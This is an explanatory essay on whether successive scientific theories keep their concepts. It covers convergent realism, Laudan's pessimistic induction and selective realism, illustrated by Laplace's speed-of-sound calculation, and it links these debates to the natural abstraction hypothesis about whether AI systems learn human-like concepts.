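# Scientific Concept Change as Evidence For or Against Convergent Abstractions

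## The question and the ways a concept can change

When one scientific theory replaces another, different things can happen to the old theory's concepts. One example is the change from Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation to Albert Einstein's. Newton held in 1687 that any two bodies attract each other across empty space, with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, contains no such force. Instead, mass and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. Where gravity is weak and bodies move slowly, Newton's equation follows from Einstein's as a very close approximation, and engineers still use it to plot most spacecraft trajectories. Newton's equation and most of his predictions therefore survived,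 but it is harder to say whether the concept of gravitational force did.

The general question is whether good theories of the same world end up with the same concepts. A concept here is an abstraction, which keeps a little information about a thing and discards the rest, as temperature does for a gas. If the world favours certain abstractions, investigators who start from different places should arrive at the same ones, and later theories should tend to keep the abstractions of earlier theories. Philosophers have argued over the historical record since the late nineteenth century, mostly in debates about whether science correctly describes what we cannot observe. AI researchers have recently taken up the same question because they want to know whether a machine that learns about the world will form the same concepts as people.

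### Four claims about convergence

Here, convergence means that different investigators, or successive theories, arrive at the same concepts or at concepts that can be translated into each other. People use the word for claims of very different strength. Each claim below adds a requirement to the one before it.

1. Investigators converge on the same predictions: they expect the same observations.
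2. They converge on the same relations: the quantities in their theories depend on one another in the same way, whatever those quantities belong to.
3. They converge on the same division of things into kinds: they count the same things as electrons, acids or planets.
4. They converge on the same explicit concepts: they define those kinds in the same or intertranslatable terms, and reason with them.

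Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. The best-known gap is between the first claim and the stronger ones. Boyd (1983), in *On the Current Status of the Issue of Scientific Realism*, sets out the empiricist argument, which starts from the premise that for any theory, one can construct arbitrarily many others that make the same observable predictions but contradict it about what cannot be observed. Boyd, a realist, resists the conclusion that no evidence could favour one of these theories over the rest, but agreement in prediction alone does not pick one out. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the same difficulty, stated in terms of probability. Two agents can assign identical probabilities to every observation and still explain the observations by quite different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that are not directly observed.

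Two theories can describe the same relations but divide things into different kinds. Hendrik Lorentz's late theory of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, has the same central equations as Einstein's special theory of relativity. But Lorentz distinguished bodies truly at rest in the ether from bodies moving through it, and Einstein's theory has no such distinction. People can also divide things into the same kinds using different concepts. A zoologist who groups animals by whether they have a heart and another who groups them by whether they have kidneys draw very nearly the same boundary.

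### Convergent realism

Convergent realism is the philosophical position closest to a general claim of convergence. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) argued from the success of science that if there were no electrons and no curved space-time, it would be a miracle that theories about them predict so well. He thought the natural explanation was that the theories are partly true, and that Einstein gave a better account of the same object that Newton had described partly wrongly. He took two principles from an unpublished essay by Richard Boyd: terms in a mature science typically refer to something real, and its laws are typically approximately true.

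Putnam then explained how these principles would produce convergence. Suppose a physicist wants to replace a theory that has begun to fail. If she believes that its laws are approximately true, she will consider only replacements on which those laws are still approximately true, which usually means replacements that contain them as a limiting case. This narrows her options and raises her chance of success. If she believed only that the old theory predicted well, she would need a replacement that reproduced the correct observations, which is often easier to find without preserving the old laws. Putnam took it as a fact that scientists try to preserve the old laws anyway, and he credited this practice with discoveries from Neptune to the positron. In *Realism and Reason*, he added that because earlier theories are so often limiting cases of later ones, philosophers can treat theoretical terms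 as keeping their reference through most changes of theory.

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave the position its standard formulation in order to attack it. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists five theses and concedes that probably no single realist holds them all:

- Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer ones are closer to the truth.
- Their terms genuinely refer.
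- Successive theories "'preserve' the theoretical relations and the apparent referents of earlier theories".
- New theories do and should explain why the old ones succeeded.
- Together these theses are the best explanation of the success of science, and that success confirms them.

The third thesis is the one that bears directly on concepts. It conflates two of the claims above, since a new theory can keep a relation but drop the thing that stood in it. Laudan found that his opponents gave seven different accounts of what a successor theory retains. At one end of the range, it retains the old theory's true consequences, which is little more than agreement in prediction. At the other, it retains the reference of the old theory's central terms.

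He also argued that calling earlier theories limiting cases of later ones claims too much. For one theory to be a limiting case of another, the later theory must assign a value to every variable in the earlier one, and the values must agree under suitable conditions. The later theory's ontology, the set of things it says exist, must therefore include everything in the earlier theory's. Physicists once had laws about the density and fine structure of the ether. Relativity has no ether to assign a density to, so those laws cannot be limiting cases of anything in relativity, although some laws of classical mechanics can. By this standard, Newton's theory of gravitation as a whole is not a limiting case of Einstein's either, because it includes a gravitational force and Einstein's does not. The objection is strong against anyone who says that the old ontology survives, but someone who claims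 only that relations survive can accept it.

Laudan and Putnam also disagreed about scientific practice. Laudan thought that scientists accept a successful theory whether or not it keeps its predecessor's mechanisms. As far as he knew, no one had criticised the wave theory of light for dropping those of the particle theory. If Putnam was right, some of the continuity in the record exists because scientists made a policy of looking for it, which makes it weaker evidence that the world forces certain concepts on investigators. If Laudan was right, whatever continuity remains is stronger evidence.

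### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment theory, had earlier proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but little besides its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. The hypothesis is that most systems can be summarized this briefly, that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts people already use. Wentworth regards this as an empirical claim that still needs testing. It amounts to at least the third of the four claims, and readers who are hopeful about it usually want the fourth to hold.

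The idea of convergent abstractions closely resembles convergent realism. Wentworth and Lorell ask when scientific concepts are guaranteed to carry over into the ontology of a new theory, using general relativity's reduction to Newtonian gravity as their example. This restates Laudan's third thesis as a mathematical problem, which they answer with a theorem about latent variables. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks of many designs are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and they describe their hypothesis as related to convergent realism. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, see a problem with that comparison. On a modest reading, the networks come to share a model of the statistics behind their data. The comparison with realism suggests that they are recovering the structure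 of reality itself, but the evidence concerns only relations between inputs, specifically whether two networks treat the same pairs as similar, and doesn't support that stronger claim.

The two doctrines also differ in scope, which limits what the history of science can show. Convergent realism concerns successive theories within a tradition, whose authors had usually studied the theory they replaced. Wentworth's hypothesis covers minds that may have nothing in common except the world. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends a weaker position, that systems learning in similar environments under similar pressures will often reach the same abstraction, but that a change in their architecture or training might undo the agreement. It draws an analogy with sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors. A long record of retained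 concepts in human science would fit both this position and Wentworth's.

### What an old term referred to

Whether a concept survived depends partly on what its name originally picked out. *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025) compares the two main accounts of reference, the relation between a term and the thing it picks out. On the descriptive account, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a term refers if exactly one thing fits the core description that speakers associate with the term. On the causal account, which Saul Kripke and Putnam developed in the 1970s, speakers fix a term's reference through contact with a thing or its effects, and the term keeps referring to that thing however much their beliefs about it change.

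The choice of a theory of reference determines whether some past scientific terms referred to anything. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom described electrons in a way that nothing in the world exactly fits. If the whole description fixes the reference, Bohr was talking about nothing. Putnam replied that there are particles with the right charge and mass, whose flow is the electric current in a wire, and that we should give Bohr the benefit of the doubt and take him to have meant those. Putnam would not extend the same charity to the ether, or to phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. One of his stated motives was to block the inference that if past terms regularly turn out to refer to nothing, present terms should be expected to do the same. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, object that philosophers adopted the causal theory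 out of a commitment to realism, without drawing on the history of any actual concept. The objection has force here because a theory of reference chosen to deliver continuity cannot then count as evidence of it.

Another defect of the causal account is that it makes successful reference inevitable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* notes. Scientists introduce a theoretical term to name the cause of some phenomenon, and nearly every phenomenon has a cause. If "ether" names whatever is responsible for the propagation of light, then it referred all along, however badly physicists misunderstood light. The descriptive account is too strict if the description is long, because nearly every old term then fails to refer, and too loose if it is short, because very different things can satisfy it.

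Stathis Psillos, a defender of realism, combined the two. On his account, a term refers to whatever causes the phenomena and fits the core of the theory's causal explanation of them. Rivat finds this still too permissive for the ether and too strict for gravity. It allows "ether" to refer to the electromagnetic field, since both carry light waves and store their energy, although James Clerk Maxwell's ether was mechanical and made of molecules, and the field is neither. In the case of gravity, the core descriptions conflict, because Newton's force acts instantly at a distance while Einstein's curvature transmits its effects from place to place. Yet near the Earth it seems right to say that a relation between distant masses causes falling. Rivat would instead ask whether one can specify the supposed referent within the range of conditions where the theory predicts accurately. Scientists can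 apply that test without waiting for the theory's successor.

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend doubted that terms carry over between theories in any such way. In 1962 each argued that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure. According to Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, both men held that the Newtonian and Einsteinian concepts of mass, the stock example, are too different to compare. Kuhn later narrowed the thesis to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls taxonomic incommensurability, in which translation fails only within small groups of interdefined terms, because two theories sort the same objects into kinds that cut across each other. For example, astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth. This version casts doubt on agreement about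 kinds but not on agreement in prediction. Putnam replied to Feyerabend that a theory's description of a thing does not define the word for it, so two physicists can disagree deeply about electrons and still both be talking about them.

### Four fates of a concept

A concept from an abandoned theory can go one of four ways.

- Scientists keep it, though they may revise many of their beliefs about the thing. Bohr went on using the word "electron" when he helped to create quantum mechanics.
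- They keep it as an approximation that holds within limits. Newton's gravitational force still serves near the Earth.
- They eliminate it, and something else takes over part of its role. The ether is gone, and the electromagnetic field carries light.
- It splits, because the old term covered several things that scientists now distinguish. The gene is the usual example, and Gouvêa and Brigandt cite Raphael Falk's early study of why that concept fragmented.

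These outcomes support the four claims to different degrees. Only a concept that scientists keep outright could be evidence for convergence on explicit concepts. A concept that survives as an approximation shows that certain relations hold over a certain range, and perhaps that a division into kinds is useful there. If a concept is eliminated but its role survives, that supports at most the claim about relations. When a concept splits, that is evidence against the old division into kinds, though the new, finer division may last. How an episode is classified also depends on the account of reference. A purely causal account moves the ether from the third group to the first, and a strict descriptive account moves Bohr's electron from the first to the third. Two historians who agree on every fact about an episode can therefore classify it differently.

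## Counting abandoned theories: the pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction, the most widely discussed argument from the history of science, holds that since many successful theories of the past proved false, today's successful theories probably will too. Leo Tolstoy wrote as early as 1893 that, unless his century was an exception, later generations would look on some of its science as his contemporaries looked on medieval scholasticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the remark in a controversy in Paris over the "bankruptcy of science". The modern version grew out of the inference about past and present terms that Putnam wanted to block in the 1970s. If the argument is sound, our own successors probably will not keep our concepts, so there is little reason to expect independent investigators to arrive at them.

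### Two arguments under one name

Philosophers use the name for two arguments with different conclusions. The more ambitious one is about current theories:

1. Most of the theories that scientists accepted in the past are false.
2. Therefore, by induction, most of the theories that scientists accept now are false.

As it stands, this argument undermines itself. We call the old theories false because they conflict with current ones, but if the conclusion is right, we shouldn't believe the current ones. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, sets out the usual repair, which starts from the opposite assumption, that most current theories are true. Then most past theories are false, because they differ significantly from current ones. But induction from that record makes it likely that most current theories are false, which contradicts the assumption.

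The other argument attacks only the link between success and truth. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, takes this to be what Laudan intended, and states it as follows:

1. Assume that success is a reliable test of a theory's truth.
2. Then most currently successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, since they differ significantly from current ones.
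4. Many of those past theories were also successful.
5. Therefore success is not a reliable test of truth.

The argument only takes away realists' main reason for thinking that our current theories are likely to be true. It is not a prediction that anyone will abandon one of them. Saatsi points out that its conclusion could hold even if all of them were likely to be true.

The difference matters for an objection by the philosopher Marc Lange. A board of ten directors could change membership 240 times in ten years even if nine directors stayed throughout and only one seat kept changing hands. The number of changes therefore doesn't show that most of the board will be gone within a year. A long list of discarded theories could likewise come from a few unsettled fields. Lange concluded that the pessimist needs a stronger premise, that at most moments in the past, most of the theories then accepted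 were false. Saatsi replies that the argument about success and truth doesn't need this premise. Lange's point still matters for convergence, though, because the concepts of settled fields could stay fixed however fast theories change elsewhere.

### Laudan's list and his ratio

In his 1981 paper, Laudan listed twelve theories that were once successful and well confirmed but whose central terms, we now believe, referred to nothing. He said that he could extend the list "ad nauseam". The examples from astronomy and mechanics were the crystalline spheres that supposedly carried the planets and the theory of circular inertia. Those from medicine and biology were the four humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation. The rest were the geology that relied on Noah's flood, the phlogiston theory of chemistry, the theories of heat as a fluid called caloric and as a vibration, the effluvial theory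 of static electricity, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers.

He then estimated that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we now think referred, one could find half a dozen once successful theories whose terms mostly did not. He introduced this ratio with the words "I daresay" and reported no count. Earlier in the paper he had conceded that a proper test would need an extensive sifting of the historical record, which he could not carry out there. The ratio is therefore a historian's impression and should carry only that much weight.

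Producing a real figure would be difficult. Someone would first have to decide what counts as one theory. Laudan lists the optical and electromagnetic ethers separately, although Maxwell argued that they were the same medium. The figure also depends on the standard of success, which Laudan deliberately kept loose. A theory qualified if it had worked in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. Humoral medicine meets that standard, and so does Augustin Fresnel's ether theory of light, which correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow. Finally, if Psillos's account of reference is right, the word "ether" did refer, and two of the twelve cases no longer count.

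Later philosophers have listed theories with more impressive successes. Timothy Lyons named thirteen theories in 2002, and Peter Vickers named twenty cases in 2013, including Niels Bohr's prediction of the spectral lines of ionised helium. These are better evidence that a false theory can predict well. But Lyons and Vickers also deliberately chose false theories that predicted well, so we can't use their lists to estimate how common such theories are.

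### Success as a test

Suppose that Laudan's ratio were correct. Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that it still would not show success to be a poor guide to truth, because the ratio also depends on how many theories were true to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with figures. Say that 1 theory in 50 is true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of false theories succeed as well. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and all 20 succeed. Of the 980 false ones, 49 succeed. The chance that a successful theory is true is therefore

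20 / (20 + 49) = 20/69 ≈ 0.29.

Most successful theories in this imaginary record are false, yet success is a good test of truth by the usual standards, since every true theory succeeds and only one false theory in twenty does. A theory's success raises the probability that it is true from 2% to 29%. The same test gives Laudan's ratio of six false successful theories to one true one if 1 theory in 121 is true, because 6 of the 120 false theories succeed. If scientists later improved at proposing theories, so that half of their proposals were true, a successful theory would be about 95% likely to be true under the same test.

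Saatsi objects that this defence needs a large pool of theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and that nobody can say which theories belong in it. The pool might include only the proposals of eminent scientists, or everything that journals printed, and the false-positive rate changes with the choice. Saatsi also sees no reason why philosophers should care about theories that never worked. The difficulty is serious because the 5% figure is meaningless without the pool.

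Colin Howson argued that realists make the same base-rate mistake when they infer a theory's truth from its success. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* explains the charge with a medical test that detects 95% of cases of a disease. A positive result does not show that a patient probably has the disease unless one also knows how common it is. In the imaginary record with 1 true theory in 50, someone who believed every successful theory would be wrong about 71% of the time. Lewis's objection therefore blocks the pessimist's conclusion without supporting the realist's. To go further, either side would need to know how often scientists propose true theories, which can't be learned from a list of past successes.

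### Random samples of theories

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked examples with a random sample. In 2013 he searched for the word "theory" in four Oxford reference works (dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of modern science). He found 124 instances and drew 40 at random. By his classification, scientists accept about 72% of the 40, have abandoned 15% and still debate 12%.

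In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016), Mizrahi repeated the exercise with the things that theories say exist. He searched the chemistry and physics dictionaries and the historical companion for "theory", "entity" and "posit". The search returned 1,046 entries, and he again drew 40 of them. He classed 32 as accepted (including electrons, enzymes and isotopes), three as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and five as debated (preons, supermembranes, superstrings, the multiverse and jumping genes).

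The classification gets two theories wrong, jumping genes and epigenesis. Jumping genes are stretches of DNA that move from one place in a genome to another. Barbara McClintock discovered them in maize in the 1940s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1983, and geneticists no longer doubt that they exist. Epigenesis is the doctrine that an embryo's organs form step by step rather than being present in miniature from the start. Biologists kept the doctrine but gave up the vital forces that some eighteenth-century supporters used to explain the process. Correcting both entries gives 34 accepted, 2 abandoned and 4 debated, which favours Mizrahi's conclusion. Another discrepancy counts against it. He writes in a note that caloric theory and phlogiston turned up in the sample, but neither is in the published table.

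The 32 accepted entries also overlap. Five are ions or kinds and arrangements of ions, and three are kinds of chemical bond. Mesomerism and resonance, which he counts separately, are two names for the same idea in chemistry. The count can therefore include one well-established concept several times.

A sample of 40 is large enough to show that most entries in these books do not name abandoned things, but it is more doubtful that the books represent the history of science. Ruhmkorff objected that three of the four sources for the 2013 sample are not primarily historical, so current theories may be over-represented. A chemistry dictionary, for example, mainly explains the terms that chemists use. The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), by a philosopher who professes no firm view on realism, raises the same worry and suggests looking at the historical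 companion alone. It adds that recent theories have had less time to meet contrary evidence. Mizrahi answers that the dictionaries also have entries on discarded theories and that the companion reaches back to the Renaissance. His answer shows only that abandoned theories could have entered the sample, and two of his three sources in 2016 were still dictionaries of current science.

This problem is worse in his other samples. He searched journal articles from the early 1980s to 2016 for forms of the verb "posit", took 50 results each from the life sciences and physics, and found 32 current posits in the life sciences and 42 in physics. He compared these totals with the twelve items on Laudan's list. But physicists writing in 1990 would hardly have posited caloric, even if most earlier theories had been abandoned. The physics list also includes the multiverse, which he had classed as debated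 in the other sample.

Mizrahi's timelines are more informative. Phlogiston and caloric each lasted less than a century, while chemists have kept oxygen and molecules for more than two. But scientists can also abandon concepts with a long history. Mizrahi notes that the ether, in its broadest sense, goes back to Aristotle.

### The growth of science

Ludwig Fahrbach argued in 2011 that Laudan's examples come from a tiny and unusual part of the record. The numbers of scientists and scientific papers have doubled every 15 to 20 years over the last three centuries. At that rate, half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years and three quarters from the last 30 to 40. Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during what Fahrbach calculates as the first 5% of all scientific work. He thought an opponent would struggle to find even one or two equally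 successful theories that scientists had accepted in the previous 50 to 80 years and then dropped. He took this stability as grounds for an optimistic induction that our best theories will last.

Laudan's paper contains at least one candidate outside the famous list. Until the 1960s most geologists denied that continents move sideways, and Laudan regards structural geology between 1920 and 1960 as a successful science. Fahrbach could reply that the belief that continents are fixed contributed little to that success. Even if that reply failed, one case would not overturn his claim about the general pattern.

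K. Brad Wray replies that optimists could have made the same argument in the past. When science grows exponentially, most of it is always recent. With a doubling time of 20 years, seven eighths of all the work done by 1950 dated from the previous sixty years. An optimist in 1950 could have dismissed the failures before 1890 as a small and unrepresentative sample, and an optimist in 1890 could have said the same of the failures before 1830. According to Wray, scientists later abandoned theories from both periods, so the argument would have misled people each time. He overstates the failures of the later period, which produced general relativity, quantum mechanics and the chromosome theory of heredity, all of which are still accepted. But his reply does show that the growth of science alone cannot justify confidence in current theories.

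Fahrbach's measure of effort is also a poor measure of how well theories have been tested. Florian Müller observed that basic results usually take much less work than progress in an advanced science, so the second million papers may test a theory less than the first thousand did. Evidence that later theories have passed harder tests would help the optimist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this case against Wray, whose argument seems to put general relativity at the same risk of being abandoned as Aristotle's crystalline spheres, even though the evidence for general relativity is far stronger.

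Roush (2010), in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that pessimists must show why our predecessors' unreliability is relevant to our own. *Small-r realism* (2026), a draft chapter by John Norton, rejects the induction mainly because it discounts the present evidence for every science without examining any of it. Norton would judge each science on its own evidence, though he admits that even very strong support occasionally fails.

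### Global and local inductions

Ruhmkorff adds the objection that rival theories of the same phenomenon exclude one another, so refuting one can make the remaining ones more probable, just as clearing one murder suspect can increase suspicion of the others. This reasoning helps the optimist only if there are few plausible theories to eliminate and the true one is among them. Ruhmkorff illustrates the second condition with an urn that should contain 99 white balls and one red ball, which stands for the true theory, but there is a 10% chance that the red ball is missing. After someone has drawn 50 white balls, that chance has risen only to 18%, but it reaches 53% after 90 and 92% after 99. How much a run of failed theories should discourage us depends on the initial chance that the true theory is missing from the candidates, and in science nobody knows that chance.

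He thinks pessimistic inductions work better when they are local, meaning they cover one field or method over a limited period. His example is a 2005 study by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who followed up medical papers with more than 1,000 citations each. Later and more powerful studies contradicted 16% of them, and found effects less than half as large as first reported in another 16%. Nobody had retested 24%, and of the rest, 41% failed in one of these two ways. One of the papers that failed reported that hormone therapy greatly reduced women's risk of coronary disease, whereas later trials found that it made coronary outcomes worse.

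Unlike Laudan's count, this one has a definite unit (the published paper), a measure of acceptance (citations), and a sample from a short period with similar methods. Ioannidis could also point to causes of the failures, such as small samples and the absence of random assignment. The conclusion is correspondingly narrow, giving reason to distrust an early finding about a treatment but not the germ theory of disease. Ruhmkorff also denies that many local inductions could add up to a global one, since the investigators would have to trust the statistical methods behind their verdicts.

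### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford shifted attention from theories to the scientists who choose between them. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the rivals they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the same evidence supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. If scientists still have this limitation, many current theories probably have equally well-supported alternatives that no one has thought of.

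Stanford's most detailed case is heredity in the nineteenth century. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body throws off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and build the corresponding parts in the offspring. A child would then resemble its parent because the parent's body helped to make the child's. Another explanation is that both bodies develop from the same line of hereditary material, which is passed down the generations and doesn't come from the parent's organs. Stanford argues that this explanation never occurred to Darwin. He finds a similar blind spot in August Weismann, who assumed that cells become different by receiving different portions of the hereditary material, when in fact most cells keep the whole set and use different parts of it.

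Ruhmkorff replies that cases like these show, at most, that individual scientists are bad at spotting alternatives when they exist. The cases do not show that any exist now, and a scientific community may notice what one person misses. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton, for instance, moved towards the idea of a continuous hereditary material within a few years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument needs support from the older induction. If later theories keep much of what earlier ones contained, the alternatives nobody has conceived yet may be less radical than Kyle Stanford supposes.

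Even so, his argument bears on convergence more directly than a tally of failures does. People who share an education and know the same mechanisms may agree because they overlook the same possibilities. Their agreement is then evidence about their imaginations as well as about the world, even if the theory they agree on is never overturned.

### Theories and concepts as units

All these counts, except Mizrahi's samples of posits, use a theory or a finding as the unit. But a theory can be false while most of its concepts remain usable. Suppose a theory contains ten concepts, each with an independent 90% chance of surviving the next change. The chance that all ten survive is about 35% (0.9^10). Counting a theory as abandoned whenever it lost a concept would therefore classify almost two thirds of such theories as abandoned, even though nine in ten concepts survived.

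Laudan's criterion is stricter, because he listed theories whose central terms failed to refer. His list establishes that successful theories can lose their central concepts, but it omits their other concepts, some of which have survived. Physicists who believed in caloric worked with latent heat and specific heat, and both are still in textbooks. Lyons's list of false theories includes John Dalton's atomic theory and Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic law, but chemists still use atoms and the periodic table.

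Whether a theory is true is also a separate question from whether its terms refer to anything real. Laudan gave examples of theories that referred to real things but were badly wrong about them, including the geology of fixed continents. Hardin and Rosenberg replied in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) that, on some views of reference, a theory might be approximately true even though its central terms refer to nothing. In either case, a verdict on the theory doesn't settle what happened to its concepts.

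Counting posits, as Mizrahi did in 2016, comes closer to counting concepts than counting whole theories does, but a search of reference works shows only whether a word survived. Wray's example is "planet", which astronomers kept using after Copernicus changed which bodies it covered. Mizrahi replies by appealing to the causal account of reference, but a search for the word would still miss the change in which bodies count as planets. Selective realists avoid the counting problem by asking which of a theory's assumptions produced its successes.

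## Which assumptions earned an old theory its successes

Selective realism is the view that only the parts of a theory that produced its successes deserve belief. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos developed it independently in the early 1990s. If a prediction depended on only some of a theory's assumptions, then the falsity of the others does not show that success is a poor guide to truth. Psillos (1999), in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, turns this idea into a procedure for historical cases:

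1. Choose a specific success, preferably a novel prediction, meaning one whose result the theorist did not use in building the theory.
2. Reconstruct how the scientist derived it.
3. Mark the assumptions that the derivation needed.
4. Check whether later theories keep those assumptions.

The procedure can produce evidence against realism. Psillos accepts that Laudan is right if successful derivations needed all kinds of assumptions that scientists now reject.

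The third step is the difficult one. Kitcher distinguished working posits, the things a theory's terms refer to when scientists use it to solve problems, from presuppositional posits, which apparently must exist for the solutions to be true. He classed the ether as presuppositional because one can solve the problems of optics without it. Psillos objected that Kitcher had not explained why success should support belief in some posits and not others. Calling a posit dispensable because scientists later dispensed with it would be ad hoc.

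Psillos proposed his own criterion. Suppose an assumption H, together with a theory's other hypotheses and some auxiliary assumptions, entails a prediction. H is indispensable if the rest do not entail the prediction without it and no other available hypothesis consistent with the rest could replace it. A substitute counts only if it has some independent motivation and can explain something. Otherwise, one could replace any assumption with a hypothesis that simply includes the prediction.

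### The speed of sound in air

One of Psillos's main examples is a prediction by Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed in the caloric theory of heat. In this theory, heat is an almost weightless fluid, called caloric, whose particles repel one another and are attracted to ordinary matter. Caloric was thought to raise a body's temperature when it was free but not when it was latent.

Laplace set out to correct a calculation of Newton's. The speed of a sound wave depends on how much the air's pressure rises when the wave compresses it. Newton took pressure to be proportional to density, which is true if the temperature stays constant, and this gives

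speed = √(p/ρ),

where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. According to Finn, in *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, Newton obtained 968 feet per second in 1687 and 979 in the second edition of his *Principia*, while the best measurements gave about 1,142. He closed the gap by supposing that air particles fill a tenth of the distance between them and that sound crosses them instantly. That raised the figure to 1,088, and he attributed the rest to water vapour. Later physicists rejected this explanation but found nothing better. Leonhard Euler admitted in 1759 that no one knew why sound travelled faster than the theory allowed.

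By 1802 Laplace had the answer. Air warms when something compresses it, and the compressions in a sound wave happen too fast for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. A process without gain or loss of heat is called adiabatic, and for such a process the formula becomes

speed = √(γp/ρ).

Here γ is the ratio of two specific heats of air, the heat needed to warm it by a degree at constant pressure and the heat needed at constant volume. The first is larger because air warmed at constant pressure expands. Laplace thought that some of the caloric becomes latent during the expansion. Physicists now say that the expanding air uses energy to push back its surroundings.

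*On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* (1816) contains Laplace's first full calculation of the speed of sound. Newton's formula gave 282.42 metres per second at six degrees, about a sixth below the 337.18 that members of the French Academy had measured. Laplace's correction was to multiply Newton's speed by √γ, where γ is the ratio of air's specific heats at constant pressure and constant volume. He took γ from experiments by François Delaroche and Jacques Bérard, who had found that air at 36% higher pressure gave off 24% more heat. Dividing 36 by 24 gave him a γ of 1.5 and a speed of 345.45 metres per second (the exact product is 345.9). Working backwards from the measured speed, he found that γ should be 1.4254, which is close to the modern value of about 1.4.

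The agreement was an accident. Finn points out that the heat should have risen by 36%, not 24%. With the correct measurement, Laplace's reasoning would have given γ = 1, leaving Newton's speed of sound unchanged. Deriving γ from those experiments also required assumptions about the caloric in a gas. The 1816 figure is therefore poor evidence for any part of Laplace's theory.

Laplace's calculation of 1823 is much better evidence. By then Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and his colleague Welter had measured γ directly. They apparently lowered the pressure in a vessel of air, briefly let in outside air, which compressed and warmed the air inside, and then watched the pressure fall as that air cooled. Their value was 1.3748. Using it with a small correction for water vapour, Laplace calculated the speed of sound as 337.7 metres per second, less than 1% below a new measurement of 340.9. Finn describes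 this calculation as essentially independent of any theory of heat. It needed Newton's mechanics, the measured value of γ, and the assumption that no heat escapes during a vibration. Siméon Denis Poisson made a similar calculation in the same year without committing to a theory of heat. In 1847 James Joule, who thought that heat was motion, calculated how much compression warms air and concluded that Laplace had been right.

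It is less clear that Laplace and his followers could have done without caloric. *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, by Votsis, reports an objection from the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang that Laplace used the release of latent caloric to explain why compressed air warms. Poisson then derived the general law of adiabatic processes from assumptions about caloric particles. Chang adds that no other theory of the time plausibly explained the warming. If so, caloric seems to pass Psillos's test for indispensability, since no explanatory substitute was available. Votsis agrees that Laplace and Poisson both relied on the caloric conception of heat in their reasoning.

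### Weaker assumptions that do the same work

Timothy Lyons rejected Psillos's criterion itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main complaint was that the absence of an alternative to an assumption has no bearing on whether scientists used that assumption to derive the prediction. Lyons also found the condition too vague to apply, because Psillos did not specify whether the alternative must be missing when scientists propose the theory, when they confirm the prediction, or forever. *The Historical Challenge to Realism and Essential Deployment* (Alai 2021) adds another of Lyons's points. Most respected theories in history contradicted some of their rivals' other assumptions or used the data being predicted, so hardly any would qualify as substitutes, and almost every assumption would count as indispensable. Lyons concluded that realists should credit whatever assumptions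 scientists actually used. He then listed novel predictions, including that of Neptune, that scientists had derived with the help of false assumptions.

Peter Vickers and Mario Alai repaired the criterion by changing what counts as a substitute. Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (pessimistic meta-induction), argues that a theory's success gives no reason to believe an assumption that contributed only by entailing a weaker one that would have been enough. He gives the example of a doctor who wrongly believes that a patient has an adenovirus and correctly predicts how the symptoms will develop. To make the prediction, the doctor needs to assume only that the patient has one of the cold viruses, which is true and follows from the diagnosis. The prediction's success therefore doesn't support the more specific claim that the virus is an adenovirus.

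The same reasoning applies to a real case, Bohr's prediction of the spectrum of ionised helium. Bohr assumed that electrons circle the nucleus in certain permitted orbits. It follows that an electron in an atom can have only certain energies, and the derivation needs only this consequence. Physicists have since abandoned the orbits but still accept the energy levels.

Alai requires the weaker assumption to be part of the original one. "It is April" entails "it is April or the streets are wet", but the second sentence introduces a new subject, so Alai does not want it to count as a substitute. His example of a proper part comes from a version of Newton's theory in which a demigod inside each body pulls on the demigods in other bodies with the force given by Newton's law. The law is part of that theory and yields all its predictions, so none of them supports belief in demigods.

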